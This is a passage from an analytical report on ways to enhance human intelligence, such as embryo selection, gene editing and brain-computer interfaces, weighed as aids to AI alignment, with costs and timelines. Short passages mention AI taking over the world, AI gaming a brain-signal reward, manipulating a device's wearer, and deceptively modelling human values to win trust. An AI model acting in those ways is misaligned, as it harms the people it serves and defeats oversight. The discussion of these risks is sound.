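Geneticists build a score by comparing many unrelated people, and some of the differences they find have nothing to do with a child's own biology. Clever parents pass on their genes but also choose schools and fill the house with books, so their variants can look more useful than they are. Schooling may also differ between ancestral groups. A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 LessWrong post, pointed out that even variants for skin colour could turn up in a study of IQ for this reason. Siblings share parents and a home, so these influences don't help to tell one embryo from another. A critic in the same discussion multiplied the estimated effects by 0.824 to correct for this, which would reduce 5.7 points to 4.7.

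Ancestry matters because cheaper tests read marker variants. Most markers do nothing themselves, but they are informative because people tend to inherit them with nearby variants that do have an effect. These pairings differ between populations, and most people in the genetic databases have European ancestry. In *The practical guide to superbabies*, GeneSmith (2026) guesses that Central Asian parents would gain 15–25% less than Europeans.

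The number of usable embryos is also lower than the number tested, because some fail to implant and parents reject others that have a high risk of disease. If a couple lost half of ten embryos, they would be choosing the best of five, for a gain of 4.3 points before the family correction and 3.5 after it.

GeneSmith, a pseudonymous writer who has worked in the industry for several years, puts the present gain from ten embryos at about eight points. This is higher than the formula gives for a 12% score, and it rests on a newer predictor from the company Herasight. According to GeneSmith, the IQs of siblings have a spread of 10.6 points, which falls to 9.3 once Herasight's prediction is known. That makes it possible to check his figure. The predictions themselves must have a spread of

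√(10.6² − 9.3²) ≈ 5.1 points

and 1.54 × 5.1 gives 7.8 points. So the claim is consistent with the accuracy GeneSmith reports, which amounts to explaining about 23% of the variance among siblings. Whether the predictor is really that accurate is a separate matter, and GeneSmith joined Herasight while drafting his guide.

Many geneticists are unconvinced by these scores. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, says in NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) that current evidence does not support their accuracy, safety or clinical value for embryos. She is particularly doubtful about complicated traits such as IQ. GeneSmith replies that several published studies have tested scores on siblings, who differ from each other in the same way that one couple's embryos do. That is the right test of whether a score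 can rank embryos, and it answers much of the criticism for ordinary embryo selection. But the scores are imprecise for any one child. If parents pick an embryo that Herasight predicts will be eight IQ points above the couple's average, the child still has about a one in five chance of falling below that average.

### Prices and uptake in 2026

GeneSmith estimates that most couples will pay between $55,000 and $150,000 in all. A round of IVF in the United States costs $14,000 to $40,000, and a woman aged 25 to 35 usually needs two to four rounds to produce enough embryos to choose from. Testing adds $7,000 to $70,000.

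Four companies have most of the market. Herasight charges $50,000 for its standard package, which includes IQ and height, and $20,000 for a ten-embryo health package that leaves IQ out. Orchid and Genomic Prediction screen only for disease. Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo in 2025, according to the newsletter Rational Optimist Society. Genomic Prediction is the cheapest of the four. Nucleus, the fourth company, also predicts traits such as eye colour and left-handedness. GeneSmith, who now works for a competitor, advises parents to avoid Nucleus because he considers many of its estimates misleading.

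These prices are well above the cost of the laboratory work. Branwen estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that selection would add $1,500 plus $200 per embryo to the cost of IVF, or $3,500 for ten embryos. Herasight's standard package costs 14 times as much. Once a company has read an embryo's DNA for a health report, predicting its IQ costs almost nothing more, so competition could lower the price substantially.

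Few people have used these services. The companies told NPR that they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of babies had been born.

For AI safety, the useful measure is how many exceptional adults the money produces. Suppose 10,000 average couples each had a child who gained eight IQ points. Assuming a normal distribution, about two of the children would have an IQ of 160 or more, compared with fewer than one without the gain. At GeneSmith's prices, the couples would have spent between $550 million and $1.5 billion. If the parents were exceptional and their children would have averaged 130 anyway, the same gain would raise the number above 160 from about 20 to more than 100, at a cost of very roughly $5–15 million for each additional one. Parents would mostly pay for this themselves, for their own reasons, so a donor might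 get some of the benefit without paying. An IQ of 160 is still 45 points below TsviBT's target.

### Selection over several generations of cells

A second round of selection, among the offspring of the best embryos, would add several more points. Normally the embryos must become adults before they can have offspring, but laboratory-made eggs and sperm would remove that wait. Technicians would take stem cells, which can develop into other types of cell, from one couple's best embryo and turn them into eggs. They would fertilise these with sperm made from another couple's best embryo, score the new embryos and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could make the modest effects of embryo selection very large.

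TsviBT favours a version without embryos, called iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes into a single new set. If technicians could trigger meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could score the results, fuse the best pair and repeat. TsviBT estimates this would give more than ten standard deviations of selection on a polygenic score, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work per genome.

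Choosing the best of ten siblings raises the score by 1.54 ÷ √2, or about 1.1 standard deviations of the general population, so a gain of ten standard deviations would take about nine rounds even if the variation between candidates never shrank. In practice, the variation would shrink as the best variants became common, unless technicians kept bringing in cells from other families. Finding such an embryo by chance would require testing about 10^23 embryos.

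Chromosome selection is another way to get more from the same score. Technicians would pick individual chromosomes from different sperm and assemble the best set in one egg. Each sperm carries 23 chromosomes, and a sperm with a good copy of one often has a poor copy of another. Choosing each chromosome separately avoids that compromise. If all chromosomes mattered equally, this would multiply the gain from choosing among whole sperm by √23, or about 4.8. With a 12% score, picking the best of ten whole sperm would add about four points, and picking the best of ten copies of every chromosome would add about 19. One difficulty is that sequencing destroys the DNA it reads, so technicians would need another way to identify the chromosomes to keep. Almost nobody has worked on this method. GeneSmith and kman (2025), in *How to Make Superbabies*, guess that a year and $1–3 million would at least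 show whether it is feasible.

Laboratory-made eggs have attracted much more money, because they would help the hundreds of thousands of couples who cannot produce enough eggs. The start-up Conception had raised $38 million by early 2025. GeneSmith and kman prefer the approach of a rival, Ovelle, which plans to use proteins, rather than lab-grown supporting cells, to reproduce the conditions in which eggs mature. They think $50 million could bring success forward by about a year.

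### Would ten standard deviations yield 50 IQ points?

TsviBT converts selection on a score into IQ with a short calculation. A score that explains more than 12% of the variance has a correlation with IQ of more than √(1/9), or one third. Raising a genome by ten standard deviations on the score should then raise IQ by at least

10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations ≈ 50 points.

The arithmetic is correct if the relationship between score and IQ stays linear over the whole projected increase, but no one has data on scores that high. In a sample of a million people, the highest score would be just under five standard deviations above the mean, so no one in the sample would reach the upper half of that increase.

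There is some reason to expect the line to continue. *How to Make Superbabies* argues, in replies to comments, that the effects of most known variants for intelligence add together, whatever other variants a person has. It also cites modern broiler chickens, which are about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly because breeders combined existing variants for size in the same birds.

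But additivity in ordinary people is weak evidence about a genome in which nearly all the variants point the same way. A commenter compared genes to the settings of a machine learning system. Suppose many variants each slightly raise the same feature of the brain, and most people are slightly below the best level. Each variant would look helpful in population studies, but someone who had all of them could go far past that level. The chicken results don't settle this, since body weight is a much simpler trait than reasoning, and broilers are unhealthy. GeneSmith and kman attribute the broilers' poor health to breeders who put productivity first, but they still recommend keeping the first generation of enhanced children close to the natural human range.

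The correction for family effects applies here as well. Multiplying 50 points by 0.824 leaves about 41, before any allowance for overshooting.

Even the full 50 points would fall short of TsviBT's goal. The child of average parents would have an expected IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 already reaches. Reaching seven standard deviations with this score would take about 20 standard deviations of selection, which makes the extrapolation problem far worse. Exceptional parents or better scores would help. If a score explained 33% of the variance, ten standard deviations of selection would yield about 86 points on the same assumption. Collecting more data may therefore be among the best uses of money on this route. GeneSmith and kman expect the gains from editing to more than double if any one of about a dozen large biobanks, which store DNA and health records, tried to gather more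 IQ results.

The $100,000 per genome covers only the cost of using the method once it exists, not the research needed to induce meiosis in these cells, the trials or the fertility treatment.

### Why the cell's epigenetic state is the main bottleneck

Even if a laboratory makes a cell with exactly the genome it wants, whether that cell can become a baby still depends on its epigenetic state, the chemical tags and packaging on its DNA that determine which genes are active. A skin cell and a fertilised egg have the same genes but very different tags. Some genes need different tags depending on which parent they came from, a pattern called imprinting. Eggs and sperm acquire the right tags as they mature in the body, but cells grown for months in a dish can lose them.

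Cloning shows what happens when this goes wrong. Many cloned animals are born with defects, even though they start with the genome of a healthy animal. TsviBT divides the problem into knowing which epigenetic state leads to healthy development and putting a cell into that state. He considers the second task the main bottleneck for strong enhancement, and thinks making a cell with the chosen genome is "probably not that hard" by comparison.

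The most promising recent result comes from Sergiy Velychko, who worked on stem cells at a Max Planck Institute in Germany. Researchers normally make stem cells by activating four proteins in skin cells. Velychko altered one of these proteins to create a version called super-SOX. The resulting stem cells resembled those of a very early embryo. GeneSmith and kman report that mouse embryos made from one line of these cells led to live births 90% of the time. Human stem cells made with super-SOX have also contributed to mouse embryos.

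This is encouraging, but the mouse cells lost some of their imprinting while they were growing. They also cannot form a placenta, so each would have to go into a donor embryo that supplied one. Velychko needs to show that the method produces healthy monkeys before anyone can responsibly try it in people. He wanted $4 million for the first experiment, in marmosets. A year after Velychko published his discovery, GeneSmith had raised only about $100,000 for him.

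Other methods leave the difficult part to the body. Chromosome selection uses chromosomes from natural sperm, which already have suitable tags. Scientists could also take sperm-producing stem cells from a man's testicles, edit them and put them back, so that the sperm mature there. They have grown these cells from human donors, and have returned such cells to monkeys that then produced working sperm. The monkeys first had chemotherapy to clear out their existing stem cells, a treatment few prospective fathers would accept.

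### Editing embryos

Editing changes chosen variants directly, so it isn't limited, as selection is, to the combinations of genes that chance supplies. Branwen notes in *Embryo editing* that the effect of editing grows steadily with the number of edits and hardly depends on how many embryos a couple has. GeneSmith and kman estimate that 500 edits would add about 50 IQ points, compared with 12 from choosing among 500 embryos. They think 300 edits, with data on a million people, could give a child a stronger genetic predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived.

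Their estimate depends on knowing which genetic variants cause the effect, which selection does not require. A marker near the causal variant is enough for choosing an embryo, but editing that marker would do nothing. Geneticists have to work out which variant in each stretch of DNA is responsible, and for most stretches they can only assign probabilities. One critic of *How to Make Superbabies* calculated that the projected gains were about 50% too high, which would reduce 50 points to about 33. One of the post's writers replied that stronger predictors would roughly cancel the errors, but conceded that outsiders could not check this because the best predictor was unpublished.

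Enhancement would also require far more edits than current techniques can make. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui injected the editing tool CRISPR into embryos that became the first three gene-edited children. This has to be done within about a day, before the embryo's cells begin to divide. Later edits reach some cells and miss others, so a sample no longer shows whether the rest of the embryo is sound. GeneSmith and kman think that about five edits might be possible in that time. That could be enough to prevent some inherited diseases, but it would make almost no difference to IQ, which depends on thousands of variants.

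To make hundreds of edits, technicians would work on stem cells instead. They would make a few changes, grow copies, discard the damaged cells and repeat. The best result GeneSmith and kman knew of in early 2025 was about ten edits in total, a fiftieth of what their 50-point estimate requires. Strong editing therefore needs two breakthroughs, one to make enough edits and another to solve the epigenetic problem in the finished cell.

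Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor and author of a book on the future of reproduction, thinks genetically enhancing intelligence is a very long way off. He told Paul Froelich: Uncensored's *The Billionaire Broligarchs Want to Live Forever* (2026) that people cannot edit genes for intelligence, and that a mistake in one gene could be catastrophic. He is right about what people can do now. His pessimism about the distant future is harder to assess, because the obstacles are specific and scientists are making progress on some of them.

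The development budgets that GeneSmith and kman set out are small:

| Project | Sum | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Many edits in one stem cell | $8 million | Significant progress towards dozens or hundreds of edits |
| Super-SOX in marmosets | $4 million | A first step towards demonstrating safety |
| Chromosome selection | $1–3 million | A year's work to find out whether it is feasible |
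| Eggs from stem cells | $50 million | Progress about a year sooner |

These sums add up to about $65 million, less than Schons expects the first fly or fish emulation to cost, but they pay only for next steps, not a finished treatment. A full budget would include larger primate studies, human trials, years of medical follow-up and failed projects. Nobody has published a convincing total, but several hundred million dollars seems a more realistic minimum.

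Once a method worked, the cost of using it would probably not be the main limit. If each genome cost $100,000 and each couple spent another $150,000 on fertility treatment and testing, a thousand children would cost $250 million. Finding a thousand couples willing to go first might be harder than raising that money. Vesoulis (2026) reports in *Unnatural Selection* that prominent Silicon Valley investors are already backing embryo start-ups, partly in response to fears about AGI.

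### Editing the brains of adults

TsviBT puts the ceiling for adult editing at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The gain is limited because many of the genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is growing, and changing them at 35 cannot rebuild the brain. Some periods of rapid learning are over by then, and many cells would never receive the edits.

The hardest part of editing genes in an adult brain is delivery. The editing molecules would have to reach a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons, whereas an embryo starts as a single cell. The molecules also sometimes damage DNA, and damaged neurons can't be picked out and thrown away as damaged stem cells can in a laboratory.

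Existing treatments are far simpler. Verve-102, for example, permanently lowers cholesterol by switching off one gene in the liver, one of the body's most accessible organs, whereas raising intelligence would take hundreds of edits throughout the brain. GeneSmith calls the technology for adults "much harder" than embryo selection. Without a delivery method, there is no basis for estimating a price per patient, and any date for such a treatment is a guess.

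If delivery became possible, this would be the fastest genetic method, because it would not require waiting for children to grow up. But the first people treated would be healthy and would risk brain damage for an uncertain benefit, and regulators usually accept that kind of risk only to treat serious illness.

### What the law allows

American law leaves embryo selection for non-medical traits largely unregulated, while Britain prohibits selecting embryos for IQ, according to *Increase a baby's IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?*, a summary of an article. GeneSmith writes that polygenic screening may be technically possible in Australia but is so difficult that he advises couples to travel abroad. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) called for tighter regulation of the American companies.

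Editing faces a higher legal barrier. When GeneSmith and kman wrote in early 2025, a clause in the annual US spending bill stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to edit the human germline. Congress has to renew this clause every year, so it could lapse without being repealed. More than a dozen countries had no ban, and Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates allowed exceptions to theirs, mostly for health. The first legal uses will almost certainly be to prevent inherited disease. Those uses could show that a few edits are safe, but they would not by themselves permit hundreds of edits to raise intelligence.

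A company could save some years by moving to a permissive country. But the widespread condemnation of He Jiankui's experiment suggests that this might cause a scandal and lead other governments to tighten their laws.

### How long it takes

Embryo selection needs no further research before it can be used. A couple who started IVF today could have a child in a year or two, and the child might begin working as a researcher in the 2040s. All the stronger methods would take longer because they must be developed before a child can be conceived with them.

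Suppose laboratory and animal research takes five years, the first human trials and legal approval take three more, and IVF and pregnancy add one. If the child starts useful research at 15, TsviBT's lowest figure, that happens after 24 years, in 2050. If the stages before IVF take twice as long and the child starts at 25, Zucco's highest figure, it happens after 42 years, in 2068. TsviBT compares having strong enhancement in 40 years with having it in 50, which fits the slower schedule better.

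More money would mostly shorten the research stage. Funders could pay for several methods at once, as GeneSmith and kman recommend, so that one failure would not delay the work by years. They put the price of a year's progress on eggs at $50 million, which might be a bargain for anyone who expects AGI late in the century.

Testing could add a second generation to the wait. Doctors can check within months whether an enhanced baby is healthy, but no one can be sure that a heavily altered genome produces a stable, brilliant adult until one exists. GeneSmith's argument that siblings already provide the evidence works for embryo selection, where every child is within the normal range, but not for children with hundreds of edits. A cautious programme would create a small first group and wait about 20 years before expanding, so most of the researchers would not arrive until the 2070s or later. A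 faster programme would create thousands of children before anyone knew how the first had turned out, and any hidden harm would affect all of them.

TsviBT argues that enhancement could help before any of these children grow up, by showing that humanity has an alternative to gambling on AGI. Otherwise, enhancement will help only if AGI arrives late. In early 2025 GeneSmith and kman saw a more than 50% chance that AI would take over the world before the first such generation grew up, and described enhanced children as a backup plan. By 2026 GeneSmith thought it "quite unlikely" that these children would have time to make a difference before someone built a superintelligence.

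## Brain-computer interfaces: early devices and the distance to enhancement

Adults could use a brain-computer interface, so this route would avoid the longest delay in genetic enhancement, which is waiting for children to grow up. But nobody has shown how a device could make a healthy person think better, and companies are working on the easier goal of restoring abilities lost through injury or disease. A third goal is to use recordings of brain activity to teach AI systems what people value, and some of that work might not require surgery.

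### Restoring lost function

The best-known company in the field is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident eight years earlier, became the first person to receive its implant. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of skull and a robot then sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about moving a cursor, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons and software moves the cursor.

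Two years later Neuralink had 21 participants in four countries, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's own announcements. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) reports 26 for June, but that figure comes from a social-media post. In July 2024 Musk had predicted about 1,000 implanted patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

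Neuralink's competitors use very different designs:

| Company | Founded | Electrodes | Where they go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchron | 2012 | 16 | Inside a blood vessel in the brain |
| Paradromics | 2015 | About 1,600 | In the brain, for restoring speech |
| Neuralink | 2016 | 1,024 | In the motor cortex |
| Precision Neuroscience | 2021 | 4,096 | On the surface of the brain |

Not all of these electrodes work after implantation. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled back from his brain within weeks, which left 10–15% of his electrodes working. In the second patient, 39% of the electrodes worked, or about 400, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink made changes after Arbaugh's case and says the signal was better in 18 of the 20 participants after him.

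About 100 people across all companies and universities had a research implant for movement or communication in 2026. This estimate comes from BCI Intel, an anonymous website, but it is consistent with a 2025 report in The Debrief of fewer than 100. Precision Neuroscience (2026) reports more than 100 procedures, which is not a count of people living with an implant. More than 200,000 people have some kind of brain or nerve implant, mostly deep brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

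Brain-computer interfaces are better funded than the other enhancement routes. Neuralink had raised $363 million by 2022 and announced another $650 million in June 2025. Precision has raised $430 million since 2021. Science Corporation, which a former Neuralink president co-founded, raised $400 million in November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (2026). Together the three companies have raised more than $1.8 billion, while brain emulation receives perhaps $30 million a year.

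Even well-funded companies take a long time to reach patients. Neuralink took nearly eight years from its founding to its first human implant, and Synchron took ten to reach its first American patient. No regulator had approved a Neuralink device by the end of October 2026. According to Realitatea's *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026), the company announced in November that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had agreed to a pivotal trial, the main study before an application for approval. If the trial and subsequent review took three or four years, approval would come around 2030, some 14 years after the company's founding.

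Neural implants have often taken decades to get from first human use to approval. Surgeons tried the first cochlear implants, which restore hearing, in 1957, and the FDA approved them for adults in 1984. Deep brain stimulators took about as long, from the late 1960s to 1997. Science Corporation's PRIMA chip reached German patients only five years after the company's founding, but it goes into the eye and so avoids brain surgery. Some of the development time can't be shortened by doing more work in parallel. Neuralink's first trial will follow its patients for at least five years, according to Contrary Research's *Building Brain-Computer Interfaces*, because nobody knows how well the hardware lasts.

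Neuralink measures its users' control in bits per second, roughly the number of yes-or-no choices they can convey each second. A healthy person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, and several participants have reached that range. Some have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The device could transform the life of someone who cannot move, but a healthy researcher would need brain surgery to get about the same control as a mouse provides.

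More electrodes have not brought a proportional improvement either. Neuralink's first patient reached 4 to 10 bits a second with 1,024 electrodes, and Paradromics, a rival, claims that academic devices achieved about the same with up to 256. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims over 200 bits a second for its own device, on a benchmark the company introduced itself. Even if patients reach that speed, the device would only help people express their thoughts faster, and the difficulty of alignment doesn't come from slow typing.

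### Making a healthy brain think better

Engineers can restore movement because they know roughly what signals in the motor cortex mean. They also know enough about the visual cortex to attempt artificial sight. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would turn camera images into patterns of electrical stimulation, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026). Musk says its first users' vision would resemble Atari graphics. He promised a first human implant by the end of 2025, but Neuralink had not reported one by November 2026.

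Blindsight would write signals into one of the best-understood regions of the brain. Researchers have no comparable understanding of reasoning, so an engineer who wanted to help someone find the flaw in an argument would not know which neurons to stimulate, or in what pattern. Adding electrodes does not solve this problem, which is TsviBT's main objection to connecting a brain to a computer.

*Prosthetic connectivity* (TsviBT, 2022) considers artificial links between sites in the same brain. A device would read signals in one area and write them into another, relying on the neurons at both ends to adapt to the connection. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives an anatomical reason why this could help. White matter, the insulated fibres that carry signals over long distances, makes up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's. These fibres take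 up space and use a lot of energy, so communication between distant areas is presumably very useful. TsviBT guesses that wires or optical fibres could carry more information, faster and in less space.

Two people could also connect their brains to each other. TsviBT thinks this might work with a hundredth as many connections, close to what existing implants offer, and he considers it worth trying for that reason. The pair could share half-formed ideas without putting them into words. He is unsure whether this would make them much better at solving philosophical problems, and that doubt seems right, because colleagues can already talk to each other and nobody knows how much the slowness of speech limits them.

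A synapse often carries signals in both directions, and the return signals may matter for learning. Both kinds of link would lack these return signals because their electrodes would pass on pulses in only one direction.

Electrodes also damage the brain. Neuroscientists call the number of neurons that a device kills for each one it records its "butcher number". The figure is about 200 for the Utah array, a rigid grid of needles that researchers have used in people for two decades, and about 2.5 for Neuropixels, a thin probe used mostly in animals. The damage from a million connections would be

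Utah array: 200 × 1 million = 200 million dead neurons

Neuropixels: 2.5 × 1 million = 2.5 million dead neurons

At the average density of 70,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, the first figure is nearly three cubic centimetres of brain, which no healthy person should accept losing. The second is about 36 cubic millimetres, or 0.003% of the brain's neurons. TsviBT writes that current electrodes don't scale safely to millions of connections. On these numbers, cell death alone might be tolerable with the best probes, though the losses would fall in the areas the user most wanted to improve. The number of insertions is a bigger worry, because a Neuropixels probe reads only 384 channels at a time. A million connections would take about 2,600 probes, each of which could hit a blood vessel or leave a scar.

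### How long until a million connections?

TsviBT puts current implants at fewer than 10,000 connections and thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million. That is at least a hundredfold increase. If the number doubles every seven years,

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings

6.6 doublings × 7 years ≈ 46 years

which gives a date in the early 2070s. The seven-year figure is close to a published estimate. In 2011 Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. Stevenson later shortened this to six years. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on a neuroscience blog, fitted several models to newer data and got shorter times again. Stevenson redid that analysis and found 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions.

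The starting point matters as much as the doubling time. No company in the table above has implanted 10,000 electrodes in a person, so the right-hand column below starts from Neuralink's 1,024.

| Doubling time | Basis | Years to a million from 10,000 | Years to a million from 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 49 | 73 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's first update | 40 | 60 |
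| 4.5–5.6 years | Stevenson's later analysis | 30–37 | 45–56 |
| 3.6 years | xcorr, if progress is accelerating | 24 | 36 |
| 2 years | xcorr, optical recording | 13 | 20 |

These trends come from laboratory recordings, mostly in animals, and devices for people may improve at a different rate. In 2004 a paralysed man, Matt Nagle, controlled an artificial hand through an array of about 100 electrodes. Twenty years later Arbaugh received 1,024 electrodes. The number had doubled 3.4 times, or once every six years, and at that pace devices would reach a million electrodes around 2083. If Precision's 4,096 electrodes count as the current record, the doubling time is about four years and devices would reach a million in the late 2050s. But Precision's electrodes lie on the brain's surface, where each one mostly picks up the combined activity of many neurons.

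Neuralink hopes to go much faster. Its roadmap has more than 3,000 channels by 2026, 10,000 by 2027 and 25,000 by 2028, according to McGill (2026), a personal blog. The channel count would double about every eight months and, at that rate, reach a million by about 2032. Musk's record is a good reason to discount these targets. His forecast of 1,000 patients was about 40 times too high, and his first Blindsight patient is at least a year late. Still, a well-funded company can progress faster than the academic laboratories that set the earlier trend, so the 2080s date is probably too pessimistic.

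The target of a million is even less certain than the doubling time, because it is TsviBT's guess. One reply to him is that any two distant brain regions exchange signals over only hundreds to thousands of fibres, so six implants with 1,000 to 10,000 connections each might be enough if surgeons put them in the right places. If so, the hardware is nearly ready. Others think a device would need a few hundred million connections to communicate with the brain as the brain's own parts do with each other. For comparison, roughly 200 million fibres join the brain's two halves. Going from 10,000 connections to 300 million would take about a century at seven years per doubling, and such a device might also need cables through the skull and a cooling system. Estimates of the time needed therefore range from a few years to a century, and only experiments on thinking, which no company is running, could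 narrow that range.

### Alternatives to electrodes

Methods that don't put a wire beside each neuron might avoid the slow trend altogether. The best evidence is that the optical methods described for emulation already record about a million mouse neurons at once, so the target is within reach, at least for recording. Their doubling time of about two years is short because phone makers and telecoms companies have made light sensors cheap. But one setting of the blog's model had to be set by hand, and the blog warns that the numbers "could swing wildly" with more data.

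Using light in people is much harder. It scatters in tissue, so the mouse recordings stay near the surface. The neurons also need added genes to make them glow when active, and other genes for light to control them, so a user would need gene therapy as well as an implant.

Ultrasound travels easily through soft tissue and can both detect and alter brain activity. Without special techniques, its resolution is about 100 micrometres. A cube that wide contains about 70 neurons at average density, so a basic scan blends their activity together. The scan also detects this activity indirectly, through changes in blood volume, which are slower than the neurons' electrical signals.

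Merge Labs has the most ambitious plans of this kind. It hopes to combine ultrasound with engineered molecules and eventually make hundreds of millions or billions of connections. One sceptical developer guesses that this is at least ten years away with a lot of help from AI, and 30 years away without it. Molecules spread slowly and in every direction, and it is unclear how a system based on them could track individual neurons from moment to moment.

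Science Corporation is developing a device that combines laboratory-grown neurons with a silicon chip, in the hope that the neurons will connect to the brain. UA.News' *Medtech startup Science raises $400 million at a $3.5 billion valuation* reports that the company is preparing its first human trials with Murat Günel, a neurosurgeon at Yale. If the device worked, it might make many connections without killing many cells, and those connections might carry some of the two-way signals that wires don't carry. There are no human results yet, and Günel talks about treating Parkinson's disease and brain injuries rather than enhancement.

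These are good reasons to doubt that electrodes set the limit. But nobody has shown that any of these methods can both read and write the activity of individual neurons across a large part of a human brain, as TsviBT's links would require.

No one has published a credible cost estimate for an enhancing implant. Neuralink has raised more than $1 billion over ten years for a device with 1,024 electrodes that is still in trials. A device with a thousand times as many connections that could also write signals to the brain would presumably cost several billion dollars to develop. Regulators would probably be as reluctant to allow trials in healthy people as they would be to allow gene editing in adult brains. No one knows how long an adult brain would take to learn to use the connections after surgery.

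The timing undermines this route's main attraction. Under the model in which progress is accelerating, scientists will typically record a million neurons at once by 2045. Development and trials would take another five to ten years, so the first enhanced researchers would appear in the 2050s, no earlier than children from a fast genetic programme. BCIs would be clearly faster only if far fewer connections were enough. The Foresight Institute brought 60 experts together in May 2024 to discuss brain technology and AI safety. Its report called BCIs an expensive, time-consuming and high-risk path to alignment.

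### Brain data for alignment

Neurotechnology might help with alignment without making anyone smarter, as the neurotechnology researcher Milan Cvitkovic argued in detail in 2022. AI developers learn what people want mostly from people's writing and their ratings of a system's answers. Cvitkovic suggests that brain imaging could pick up moral reactions people don't express, and perhaps distinguish sincere judgements from rationalisations. Smart glasses could record the situation that caused each reaction. Imaging could also measure wellbeing more directly than questionnaires, which depend on people's poor memory of how they felt.

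He has other uses in mind. Researchers could ask a person and an AI system the same moral question and compare how each arrives at an answer. An advanced AI could consult a "moral parliament" of models trained on many people's brain data, since real people would be too slow. Reliable lie detection could support agreements between rivals. For instance, the companies that control advanced chips could sell them only to customers who promised not to build dangerous systems and passed a lie-detection test on that promise.

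These projects would need far fewer users than a consumer product. By Cvitkovic's estimate, brain technologies take about 30 years on average to get from a first human demonstration to wide use, with a range of one to five decades. But a few dozen volunteers might be enough for alignment research, and he thinks a concerted effort could produce something useful in 10 to 20 years. Counting from 2022, that means between 2032 and 2042. His prices are low:

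| Project | Cost |
|---|---|
| A workshop to plan experiments with AI safety researchers | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Forecasts and studies of cost-effectiveness | Under $100,000 |
| A shared pool of patents, so that no company can block others | Under $100,000 |
| Open-source software for brain devices | $100,000 to a few million dollars |
| Three organisations, each with one technical project | Tens of millions of dollars over about five years |

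By comparison, he estimates that the world spends about $4 billion a year, give or take 50%, on brain technology other than drugs. Almost none of it goes toward developing the safest or most useful devices first. He also points out that these projects would employ biologists and device engineers, so they would take few people away from ordinary alignment research.

Cvitkovic acknowledges several dangers. An AI system trained to produce a particular brain signal might find ways to trigger the signal without doing anything good, much as a drug can produce pleasure. A hostile system could use a brain device to manipulate its wearer, and even a device that only reads brain activity would let the system see which attempts at persuasion had worked. Discoveries about the brain might also help developers build more powerful AI.

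A more basic problem is that better data on human values addresses only part of alignment. In Hubinger's terms, it helps with outer alignment, the choice of training objective, but much less with inner alignment. A deceptive system could have an excellent model of what people value and use it to win their trust. Comparing human and machine reasoning might help, but only if scientists could interpret both, and they can't yet reliably interpret either.

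*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 paper by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, covers a wider range of ideas. Its proposals include training AI systems partly on brain recordings, working out what goals the brain's learning serves, and using neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside AI models. The last needs no new brain data or implants, so it could produce results on the same timescale as other alignment research. Zanichelli and Payne, whose estimates for emulation and connectomics appear above, are co-authors.

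Developers still train AI mainly on text, ratings and written rules, and neither proposal has visibly changed that. The Foresight Institute has set up grants for neurotechnology and brain emulation as part of its AI safety work, the kind of funding Cvitkovic found missing. Researchers could use the Stanford Digital Brain Project's 14,000 hours of scans for a first test of whether brain data adds anything useful, by comparing a model trained on the scans with one trained only on the same volunteers' answers to questions. This comparison would cost little once the scans existed, and it should come before anyone spends tens of millions of dollars on new devices for this purpose.

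## Alignment research: known yearly spending, fast results and no agreed finish line

Alignment researchers work directly on AI systems, and some of their projects produce a measured improvement within days. Their yearly spending is fairly easy to estimate, but the total cost of alignment isn't, because researchers disagree about what it would mean to finish.

### How many people work on it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates the technical workforce at about 600 full-time-equivalent researchers, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 people did policy and other non-technical work. The author listed 70 technical organisations and estimated their staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

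The figure of 600 is too high for alignment alone because it covers all of technical AI safety, which also includes security, evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). But the count leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety, and earlier editions missed many researchers. Judging by the size of past corrections, one commenter thought the true number might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. At the field's earlier growth rate of about 21% a year, the original 600 would reach roughly 730 in 2026.

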